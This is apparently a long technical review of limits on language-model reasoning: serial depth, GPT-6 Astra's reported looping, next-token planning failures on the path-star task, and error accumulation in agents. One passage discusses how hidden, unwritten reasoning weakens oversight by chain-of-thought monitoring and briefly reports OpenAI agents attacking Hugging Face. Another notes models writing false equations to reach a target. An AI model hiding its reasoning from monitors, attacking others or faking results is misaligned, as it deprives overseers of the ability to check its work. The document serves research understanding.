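| Architecture | Bound on opaque serial depth | Longest unreadable chain with 60 layers and 1,000 written or latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 60 |
| Transformer looped 4 times | 4 times the standard bound | 240 |
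| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) | 1,060 |
| Continuous latent reasoning, as in Coconut | O(L × T(log T + log D)) | 60,000 |

Sheffield and colleagues group the full-bandwidth transformer with Coconut, even though it writes text alongside its hidden states. They also warn about looped models in which early layers can read what later passes stored for previous tokens. Results can then return to the early layers without being written as tokens, so serial depth grows with the length of the text in these models too.

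These bounds describe what an architecture allows, and a trained model may use much less. Wang and colleagues took four solutions to competition problems, averaging 420 tokens, that a full-bandwidth model had written with feedback on. They then reconstructed the model's stored results from the written text alone. After only three parallel passes, the reconstructed model favoured the same next token as the original at 99.88 per cent of positions. Three passes should not have been able to replace hundreds of sequential ones if the model had relied on long chains of hidden calculation, so it probably did most of its long reasoning in the text, as a standard model would. The sample is very small. Training also covered feedback over only two positions, so a model with more training on longer chains might rely more on hidden calculation.

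There is some evidence that feedback can replace written steps. Before instruction training, the model often solved competition problems with shorter reasoning when feedback was on. The effect was weaker after instruction training, perhaps because its example solutions came from models that had to write out every step.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

About two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn, writing in Fortune, states this as fact and says that Astra loops only part of its network. Raschka considers it likely but stresses that OpenAI had not confirmed it, and outsiders can't check because the weights are secret.

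Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He presumably meant the depth between written tokens, since the full chain gets longer with every token a model writes. If so, his statement rules out feedback like Coconut's over long stretches of reasoning, because that would make the depth hundreds of times greater.

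The statement doesn't establish whether Astra loops. A model that runs 60 layers twice is about as deep as one with 120 separate layers, and Raschka points out that OpenAI could have used more ordinary layers instead. The statement is also consistent with a large increase in depth from one OpenAI model to the next. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the rate Sheffield and colleagues project for ordinary transformers, such an increase would take years.

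Either change could help explain Astra's better answers without written reasoning, but Raschka thinks better training methods and data contributed more to its overall performance. Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture, but Sheffield and colleagues' paper, a later version of a 10 September blog post, still relies on the press reports and his statement.

The dispute about Astra is mainly about safety, because reasoning that a model never writes down is harder to monitor. A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, and researchers are only beginning to learn how to read such lists, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that written reasoning had been one of the few ways to find out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Several experts worried less about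 Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning, and that this monitoring is becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. OpenAI's safety report on Astra found its reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and less informative. Raschka thinks a more capable model may need fewer written steps, while Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear and greater depth may have contributed.

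## Does next-token training prevent learning to plan ahead?

Extra depth helps only if a model learns to use it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can prevent a model from learning this, even on problems that need very little depth. Critics of next-token prediction more often blame generation, where small mistakes add up. A program that spots mistakes and backtracks could fix that problem, but it can't help if training never taught the model which first step leads to the goal.

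### A puzzle with one decision

Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle is called the path-star task. Several arms lead out from a central starting point, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Take a graph with two arms, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8. The prompt lists the links in random order:

9→4, 7→5, 3→9, 1→8, 7→3, 5→1

It then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 4. The right answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only decision is whether to go to 3 or 5 first, which is easy to settle by working backwards from the goal. Only 9 leads to 4, and only 3 leads to 9, so the path must go through 3.

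Teacher forcing splits this answer into separate predictions, each with the true path so far as input:

| Path so far | Correct next node | Easiest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Trace the arm back from 4 |
| 7, 3 | 9 | Find the link that starts at 3 |
| 7, 3, 9 | 4 | Find the link that starts at 9 |

The last two predictions take one look-up each, because the input already contains the preceding node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, its penalty on these nodes is close to zero, so training on them changes the model little. At the first step, the model can still only guess between 3 and 5, and its average penalty is about 0.69.

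To lower that penalty, the model has to learn the whole backward search at once. If it learns to step from 4 back to 9 but then applies the wrong operation to 9, its choice between 3 and 5 is still a guess, so getting halfway doesn't lower the penalty. If the search takes l steps and the model could use any of C operations at each step, it may have to try Cˡ combinations. With ten possible operations, that is 100 combinations for this graph and 10¹⁸ for arms of 20 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge exceptions. For example, a model that tends to repeat the same operation would need to try only ten combinations.

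Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause the same problem. In their example, Bob turns on his friend Alex, and later reveals that he was a double agent who deliberately failed to defeat Alex. The writer had to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal. A model in training is given the betrayal first, so it can work out much of the revelation from the earlier text, and may never learn that the betrayal depended on the revelation. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then invent explanations for them, but they did not test this.

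### Results for transformers and Mamba

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the older pretrained transformer GPT-2 Large, and the recurrent network Mamba. Each model was trained on 200,000 graphs and tested on graphs with the same shape but different labels. The table shows how often the models wrote the whole path correctly. Arm lengths include the starting node.

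| Graph | Random choice of arm | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 48.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

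With ordinary training, no model did better than picking an arm at random. Except on graphs with 20 arms, the models had learned the shortcut almost perfectly. When placed on a randomly chosen arm, they followed it to the end at least 95.9 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Accumulating errors didn't cause the failure, since a model given the correct first node could complete even 40-node paths almost perfectly.

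Teacherless training replaces the true path in the input with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large learned three of the five graphs this way. It got the later nodes right first, which suggests it was working backwards from the goal. But without the shortcut, the task was often too hard to learn. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba learned none.

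Reversing the path made the task easy for every model except the two trained from scratch on graphs with 20 arms. In the example, the model would write 4, 9, 3, 7, which takes one backward look-up per node. So both architectures can learn the search from next-token training when the path is written in reverse. This is good evidence against the view that the architecture causes the failure.

But the shortcut is only part of the explanation. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict just the first node, which left no later nodes to copy, and the model still did no better than chance. A model apparently needs some intermediate results to learn from, and the shortcut makes the later nodes useless for that. Liu, Ash and colleagues saw something similar when they trained transformers to rearrange five objects with most of the states hidden.

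### Making the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that transformers can learn the path-star task with teacher forcing if the task changes slightly. The study used small eight-layer transformers and generated new graphs throughout training, so that the models couldn't overfit to a fixed set. Without further changes, they still failed on graphs with only nine nodes. Each of these changes made at least some small graphs learnable:

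- **Varying the goal.** The goal can be any node on the arm, not just the last one.
- **Varying the length.** Training mixes graphs with shorter and longer arms.
- **Hiding part of the path.** Blanks or random nodes replace some of the true path in the input.
- **Adding branches.** The model trains on graphs whose arms branch, and the test uses ordinary stars.
- **Ordering the links.** Each arm's links appear in order from the start outwards, though links from other arms can come between them.

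Varying the goal shows why such changes help. In the example graph, if the goal is 3, the model only has to notice that 7 links to it. If the goal is 9, it needs one backward look-up, and if the goal is 4, it needs two. Each problem is one step longer than the last, so the model can learn the search gradually. It can learn the task even though the shortcut is still available for the later nodes. According to Frydenlund, it needs training examples that break the search into smaller problems of the same kind.

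Frydenlund concludes from another experiment that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm, not in planning. Before giving the path, the model had to write out each arm's first node together with its last node, in sorted order. It learned to find and sort the first nodes but usually couldn't match them to the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. This matching involved no choice between arms, because the model only had to follow a given arm to its end.

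None of these changes worked reliably as the graphs grew, and success also depended on details unrelated to planning. Varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs when the setup was closer to the original experiment, with a fixed set of graphs, 100 possible labels, and the start and goal given after the links. Frydenlund also cites Saparov and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on more varied graphs also struggled as the graphs got larger.

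Frydenlund therefore warns against using the task as a stand-in for planning in natural text. The labels in a star graph are arbitrary, while words have meanings that make some continuations more plausible than others. Ordinary text also contains plans of many lengths. A joke may set up its ending one sentence earlier, and a detective novel 300 pages earlier. This variety resembles Frydenlund's modified tasks more than the original, so models may learn to plan over short distances and gradually over longer ones. But given the poor results on larger graphs, it is unclear how far such learning would extend.

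Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested a tree graph that is less artificial in one respect. It branches at every node on the way to the goal, so the model can't find the next node just by following the only link. With ordinary next-token training, models learned this task to some extent, and accuracy rose with data and model size. But on a star graph with two arms, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent regardless of the amount of training data. So next-token training can teach some look-ahead when every step provides a useful training signal.

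### Predicting more than the next token

Most proposed fixes keep next-token prediction and add a second training target based on text further ahead. The added parts are usually used only during training, and the finished model still writes one token at a time.

Multi-token prediction adds output heads that predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden state. Huang and colleagues trained a 16-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 star graphs with two arms of five nodes. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent.

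To explain this, they analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a star with two arms of three nodes. The model must output the middle node, while the extra head must predict the goal, which is already in the prompt. Predicting the goal trains the first layer to attend to it, so the second layer only has to find which node links to it. With ordinary training, each layer is of little use until the other works, so both are hard to improve. Huang and colleagues found the same backward search in an eight-layer transformer trained on larger stars.

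Mahajan and colleagues found that a model trained to predict one extra token failed on two-arm graphs with path lengths of six and eight, and that even four extra heads weren't enough for the longer ones. Training worked when the extra target was the set of nodes in the rest of the path, regardless of order. In the example graph, when the model is about to write 3, that set is {9, 4}, which the model can't predict by following a single link from the start.

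Long-range targets can also be noisy. In another of their experiments, each sequence contained several unrelated groups of tokens, and predicting everything to come no longer sped up learning once there were more than six groups. Their solution was to train a second language model to read text from right to left and use its hidden state as a learned summary of the text ahead. The main model then learned to predict this summary from the text so far. Because the backward model learns to predict the current token from later ones, it should keep the information relevant to that token and ignore the rest.

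*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) introduced next-latent prediction, which uses the model's own hidden states as training targets. A small network receives the current hidden state and the true next token, and predicts the next hidden state. That state must also help predict the one after it, so training encourages each state to carry information about text further ahead. Unlike latent feedback, this doesn't change how the model generates text. Models trained this way solved nearly all path-star problems with seven arms of seven nodes, while those trained with the other methods in the comparison did not.

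Teoh and colleagues also used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it can write:

90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 ÷ 30 = 24

The first product seems to lead away from 24 unless the model has already planned the last step. An ordinary model solved 33.1 per cent of problems. Next-latent prediction raised this to 54.8 per cent when predicting one step ahead and 58.7 per cent when predicting eight. Predicting eight extra tokens did almost as well, at 57.3 per cent. Most of the models' arithmetic errors came in the final equation. The models seemed to detect too late that they couldn't reach the target, and then wrote a false equation that ended with it.

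Huang and colleagues found a much smaller gain on Countdown in a different set-up. Accuracy rose from 60.3 per cent with ordinary training to 64.9 per cent when the model learned to predict seven tokens at once. The same change raised accuracy from 10.4 to 87.5 per cent on a logic puzzle where a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. An early value in such a puzzle may look harmless but make a later condition impossible to satisfy.

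A model can also predict the next token accurately while having poor knowledge of its environment. Teoh and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, and every model's preferred next turn was always legal. They then replaced three-quarters of the models' chosen turns with random legal ones. The ordinary next-token model completed a valid route 85 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the models trained with next-latent or multi-token prediction.

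### Gains on language and code

The improvements are much smaller for models trained on ordinary text and code. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) proposed one of the newest methods, which extends next-latent prediction by combining several recent hidden states into a summary and predicting what that summary will be several tokens later. Making one long-range prediction avoids some of the error that builds up over many short ones.

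| Added target | Parameters | Benchmark | Ordinary training | With added target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token after next (Mahajan and colleagues) | 8 billion | Grade-school mathematics | 71.6% | 67.8% |
| | | Competition mathematics | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| | | Programming (HumanEval+) | 47.8% | 54.1% |
| Learned summary of later text (Mahajan and colleagues) | 8 billion | Grade-school mathematics | 71.6% | 70.5% |
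| | | Competition mathematics | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| | | Programming (HumanEval+) | 47.8% | 54.1% |
| Next hidden state (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | Average of general benchmarks | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Next hidden state (Shi and colleagues) | 1 billion | Programming (HumanEval) | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Hidden states at two distances (Shi and colleagues) | 1 billion | Programming (HumanEval) | 8.8% | 11.3% |

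Mahajan and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Training with their learned summary never scored worse than predicting one extra token, but on grade-school mathematics it scored worse than ordinary training. Its 0.9-point lead on competition mathematics is smaller than the 1.7-point standard error of its score. The gain on programming is more convincing, though predicting one extra token produced the same gain without a backward model.

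The backward model also roughly doubles the total computation, because it is as large as the main model and trains for as long. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same text but didn't compare methods at equal computation. They argue that this is reasonable when developers are limited more by usable text than by computing power. Their results don't show whether an ordinary model would have done as well with twice the training.

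The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. In models with 3 billion parameters, DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction beat the learned summary on most benchmarks, but at 8 billion the learned summary was ahead on all six. Predicting further ahead wasn't always better. When the extra target was a random token from the next 32, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.8 per cent on grade-school mathematics, 8 points below the version that always predicted the token after next.

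Shi and colleagues' method scored about 2.6 points higher than ordinary training on HumanEval, which means it solved about four more of the 164 problems. Teoh and colleagues found that next-latent prediction raised benchmark scores by 0.4 points on average, with some scores rising and others falling. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token in held-out text.

The gains on text are so much smaller than those on puzzles perhaps because ordinary text seldom creates the path-star problem, or because the benchmarks seldom require a plan. School science questions, for instance, are a poor test of whether a model can prepare a twist in a novel. The results fit either explanation, but if the second is right, the methods help more than the benchmarks show.

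### Changing the order of the text

Reordering the training text needs no extra target. When adding numbers, for example, people carry from right to left but write the answer from left to right. To write the 8 in 457 + 368 = 825, a model must first work out the carries from the last two columns. If it writes the digits in reverse, as 5, 2, 8, each digit depends only on the current column and the previous carry. On three-digit sums, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer needed the fewest examples to learn when it wrote the digits in reverse. It needed more with teacherless training, and the most with the usual order.

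This works only if somebody knows a better order, which is obvious for addition but not for a novel. Written reasoning is more flexible, because a model can work out an answer in one order and present it in another. On the example graph, it could write 4, 9, 3 as a note, then give the path from 7. Frydenlund tested whether models would learn to do this on their own by letting them list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before answering. Listing them backwards would have made the task easy, but the models didn't learn to do it. They apparently need examples of the useful order, or some other training that rewards it.

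### Do ordinary models look ahead?

Next-token training rewards some planning, because nearby words often depend on later ones. To choose between "a" and "an", a writer has to know the next word. Rhyme is harder, because the last word of a line affects which words can lead up to it.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One began with a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its hidden states represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to that word but didn't rhyme. This is strong evidence that the model used the planned word to choose the words before it. But the plan covered only one short line of verse, and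 because the model had also been through post-training, the study doesn't isolate what pretraining taught it.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in much longer written reasoning. They studied two open Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 7 billion that they had trained with RL on the test tasks. For each layer, they trained a small network to predict the final answer from a single hidden state, then applied it throughout the model's reasoning.

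On one task, the model had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Predictions of its answer were close to 50 per cent accurate until it had counted the last digit, and then more than 90 per cent accurate. On another, it had to determine whether two points lay on the same loop, and its answer became predictable only after it had traced a complete path or loop. On easier tasks, early hidden states contained rough information about the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that models mostly plan the next step or so, and represent the final result vaguely at best.

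However, having a plan doesn't require knowing the answer. Someone about to count the coins in a jar knows what to do but doesn't know the total. On tasks that need many serial steps, a model shouldn't be able to give the answer before it has done them, so these results may reflect the limits of a forward pass more than a failure to plan. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which early hidden states predicted later reasoning steps and other properties of the response. They also found that signals in the model's reasoning could help identify problems that didn't need written reasoning, which let the 32-billion-parameter model skip it in up to 16.2 per cent of cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

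Teoh and colleagues measured look-ahead more directly by training models on simple synthetic stories and testing how well their hidden states could predict each of the next 20 tokens. Models trained with next-latent prediction predicted distant tokens better than ordinarily trained models, and the next token about as well. Later tokens are therefore harder to predict from an ordinary model's hidden states than they need to be. Models trained with multi-token prediction were worse at predicting the next token, and their hidden states became much less informative about tokens further ahead.

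It is harder to say whether larger models look further ahead. Xu and colleagues saw a similar overall pattern in their two models, but comparing those models is a poor test of the effect of size, because they came from different generations and only the smaller one had extra training on the tasks. A fairer test would take the same measurements on several sizes of one model, all trained on the same text. GPT-6 Astra's performance without written reasoning suggests that newer models can do more of the work a plan requires before they write anything, but it doesn't show how far ahead Astra looks when it can write at length.

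## Do errors accumulate over long tasks?

A model that has chosen the right first step still has to carry out all the others. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. As with the chains of hops earlier, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

n = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99 per cent accurate on each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps.

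| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used this kind of calculation to argue that if every token carries some risk of error, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. His slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue for optimism. Raising accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would hardly change scores on a test of short questions, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

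Both conclusions assume that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects an error. If a model with 99 per cent accuracy repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the model can complete 693 steps instead of 69. The RL-trained agents of Zhu, Jin and colleagues sometimes made such repairs after a planted mistake. Tokens also differ in how much they matter. Writing "roughly" instead of "about" does no harm, but a wrong digit in a loan balance makes every later balance wrong.

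But the formula can also be too optimistic, if one error makes the next more likely.

### Copying an expert

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars have long worried about errors accumulating. In behaviour cloning, a learner uses recordings of an expert to learn to predict the expert's action in each situation. Teacher forcing does the same with tokens as the actions. The learner sees only situations the expert encountered, so a car trained on recordings of a careful driver may have no example of how to steer away from the kerb.

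Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how quickly errors can accumulate. Suppose a learner has a small probability ε of making an error at each step, and after its first error it fails at every remaining step. In a task of H steps, the chance of an error is roughly εH and an error ruins about H/2 steps on average, so the expected loss is roughly εH²/2 steps. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that is about half a step in a task of 100 steps and about 50 in a task of 1,000. If the learner could recover after each error, it would lose only about εH steps, or 0.01 and 0.1 in these examples.

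The usual remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reaches. This is expensive, and nobody can ask the authors of the internet. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that it is often unnecessary. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty that next-token training uses, and proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

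8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward the task can give, and |Π| is the number of different policies the learner chooses from. The length of the task does not appear directly in the formula. If the only reward comes at the end, R stays the same regardless of length. If every step earns a reward, R grows with the length, so the loss grows in proportion to the length, not its square.

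Earlier proofs estimated the error at each step and then added up the damage it could do afterwards. Foster and colleagues instead considered the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence. Until they first disagree, both face the same situations. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, and the unfamiliar situations the learner may reach after a disagreement add nothing to the error estimate.

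The proof has several conditions:

- **The learner can represent the expert.** At least one setting of its weights must reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly.
- **The steps share weights.** A transformer uses the same weights for every token, so a longer task doesn't give it a separate policy to learn for each step.
- **The expert is predictable.** If the expert chooses at random between actions and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. The growth is slower when later actions can make up for an unlucky one.

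The demonstrations also have to be as long as the task, which is hard to achieve for a week of bookkeeping. Experiments agreed with the theory where the conditions held. Learners that copied an expert at simulated walking or an Atari game did no worse relative to the expert when the task was longer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

For language models, the condition most likely to fail is that the learner can represent the expert. It probably fails for text that skips its working, like the invoice for the chairs, when the missing steps don't fit into one forward pass. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied this case by comparing a trained model with the best one that the same network could have become. They proved that, for every objective of the next-token kind, the trained model's error can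 be larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but using that information may take too much computation.

### A running total

To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model the knowledge and the plan, leaving it little to do besides execute. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that gives common five-letter words whole-number values between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word as its plan and has to add that word's value to a running total. If "apple" is 34, "chair" is −12 and "river" is 50, the correct replies to those words are 34, 22 and 72.

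The team tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to give only the total. All except the smallest model in each family got the first total right every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although most models had the same perfect score on a single step. It isn't clear why larger models lasted longer. They may do the same calculation in several places at once and average out the errors, but taking a majority vote over many replies from a smaller model didn't have the same benefit.

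Accuracy on each turn also fell over time. A reply counted as correct here if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

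Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. This is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors once its context contains its own earlier errors. The assumption of constant accuracy is too optimistic here, because each mistake makes another more likely.

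Using a larger model does not solve this. Models of more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still dropped as Sinha and colleagues added errors to it. The researchers suspect that next-token training is responsible, since a record full of mistakes probably continues with more mistakes, and a model may treat its own past replies as evidence of what comes next. Their experiment shows that errors in the context cause new ones, but it doesn't test this explanation. Testing it would require comparing models with the same architecture but different training.

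Written reasoning did remove the effect in Qwen3 models. When these models could reason before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier reply was wrong. RL may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. But the set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to those turns in their new reasoning, so the old errors may have had less influence. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

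Ordinary prompting for a chain of thought was less reliable. When the context contained a history of answers without reasoning, Gemma 3 models gave another such answer despite the instruction to reason. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but accuracy fell sharply once the checks had used up the available context. Qwen3 models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

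Deleting most of the history worked much better. This is easy when only the latest total matters, but a bookkeeper who forgets earlier decisions can't trace a later error back to them.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add two. DeepSeek-R1, a version of it trained to reason, could add about 200, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. An earlier version of the paper reports more than 1,000 for GPT-5, and the latest reports 2,176.

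The versions also differ in how much weight they give this test. In a later version, the team acknowledges that a transformer could in principle add all the numbers in parallel, as in the cashier example, and adds a task in which models multiply 2 × 2 tables of numbers. Without written reasoning, the models failed to multiply even two tables. This is weak evidence of a depth limit, because one such multiplication takes only a few operations. The models also date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since followed chains of up to ten look-ups without writing anything.

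The later version also looks for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. The team read annotated records of agents' failed attempts and judged that something similar had happened in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one case, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a failed search because it lacks a better strategy.

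### Do agents have a half-life?

The running total has obvious steps, but most real tasks don't. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the number of steps with the time a skilled person needs. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI agents can complete, on 170 tasks, most of them technical. His hypothesis was that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success falls like the radioactivity of a sample:

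S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task has to be for an agent to complete it more reliably. For 80 per cent success, the task must be about a third as long as the half-life, for 90 per cent a seventh, for 99 per cent a seventieth, and for 99.9 per cent about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so its predicted task length at 80 per cent is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord judged that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted about as well as METR's, which has two, but he didn't test this formally.

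People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the data combine people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

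In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a second adjustable number, k. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is exactly 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, this changes the predictions considerably:

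| Length of task for a person | Success with constant hazard | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

So the agent would do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its estimate of how long a task agents can complete with 99 per cent reliability is about 20 times the Weibull estimate. Ord concludes that nobody knows the true length.

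Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling hazard in curves like these can't establish that agents become less likely to err as they progress through a task, because the curves compare different tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Average success falls steeply and then levels off, from 74 per cent at 10 minutes to 47 per cent at one hour and 44 per cent at two hours. The overall hazard appears to fall only because the agent fails nearly all the longer hard tasks but still completes most of the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

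Zhao proposes a test that uses repeated attempts. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task. In the example, both probabilities are 44 per cent. If the agent is more likely to complete the short task twice than the long task once, its hazard rises within tasks, and if it is less likely to, the hazard falls.

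Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's records. In an older set of records, the evidence favoured a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models. In a newer set, it favoured a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that he could check using attempts from different batches. When he kept only tasks with measured human times, the evidence didn't favour a rising hazard for any of the ten leading models.

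The test assumes that attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, but the data are not enough to confirm either. Even a rising hazard wouldn't prove that errors build up, because a task's difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs for it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running total.

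### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made steadily longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles and failed on large ones, and telling them the solution method hardly helped. The team took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was less capable than it seemed.

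The formula for accumulating errors predicts much the same pattern for a model that knows the method perfectly. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per move, a model would solve 77 per cent of towers with 8 disks, 36 per cent with 10, and under 2 per cent with 12. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate seems to collapse suddenly even though the error rate per move is small and constant.

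Several critics replied that the models had failed at execution, not reasoning. Lawsen reported that the same models could write a program that produced the complete solution. Sinha and colleagues noted that the models followed the method correctly for many moves before failing, so they must have known it. Neither reply shows that the models would have found the method for an unfamiliar puzzle, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. But both make the collapse poor evidence that the models can't reason. It is still evidence that they execute unreliably, which is what matters for a long task such as keeping a shop's books for a week.

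### A million moves and one hard step

If execution is the problem, a program outside the model can help. MAKER, a system that Meyerson and colleagues introduced in 2025, solves the Tower of Hanoi by using separate model calls for each move. Each call receives only the information needed for that move, without a history of earlier errors. For each move, the system collects answers until one leads the others by a set number of votes, and it discards answers that look suspicious. It completed more than a million moves without an error.

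The arithmetic of voting makes this less surprising. Suppose each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree. If voting stops when one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q) / q)ᵏ)

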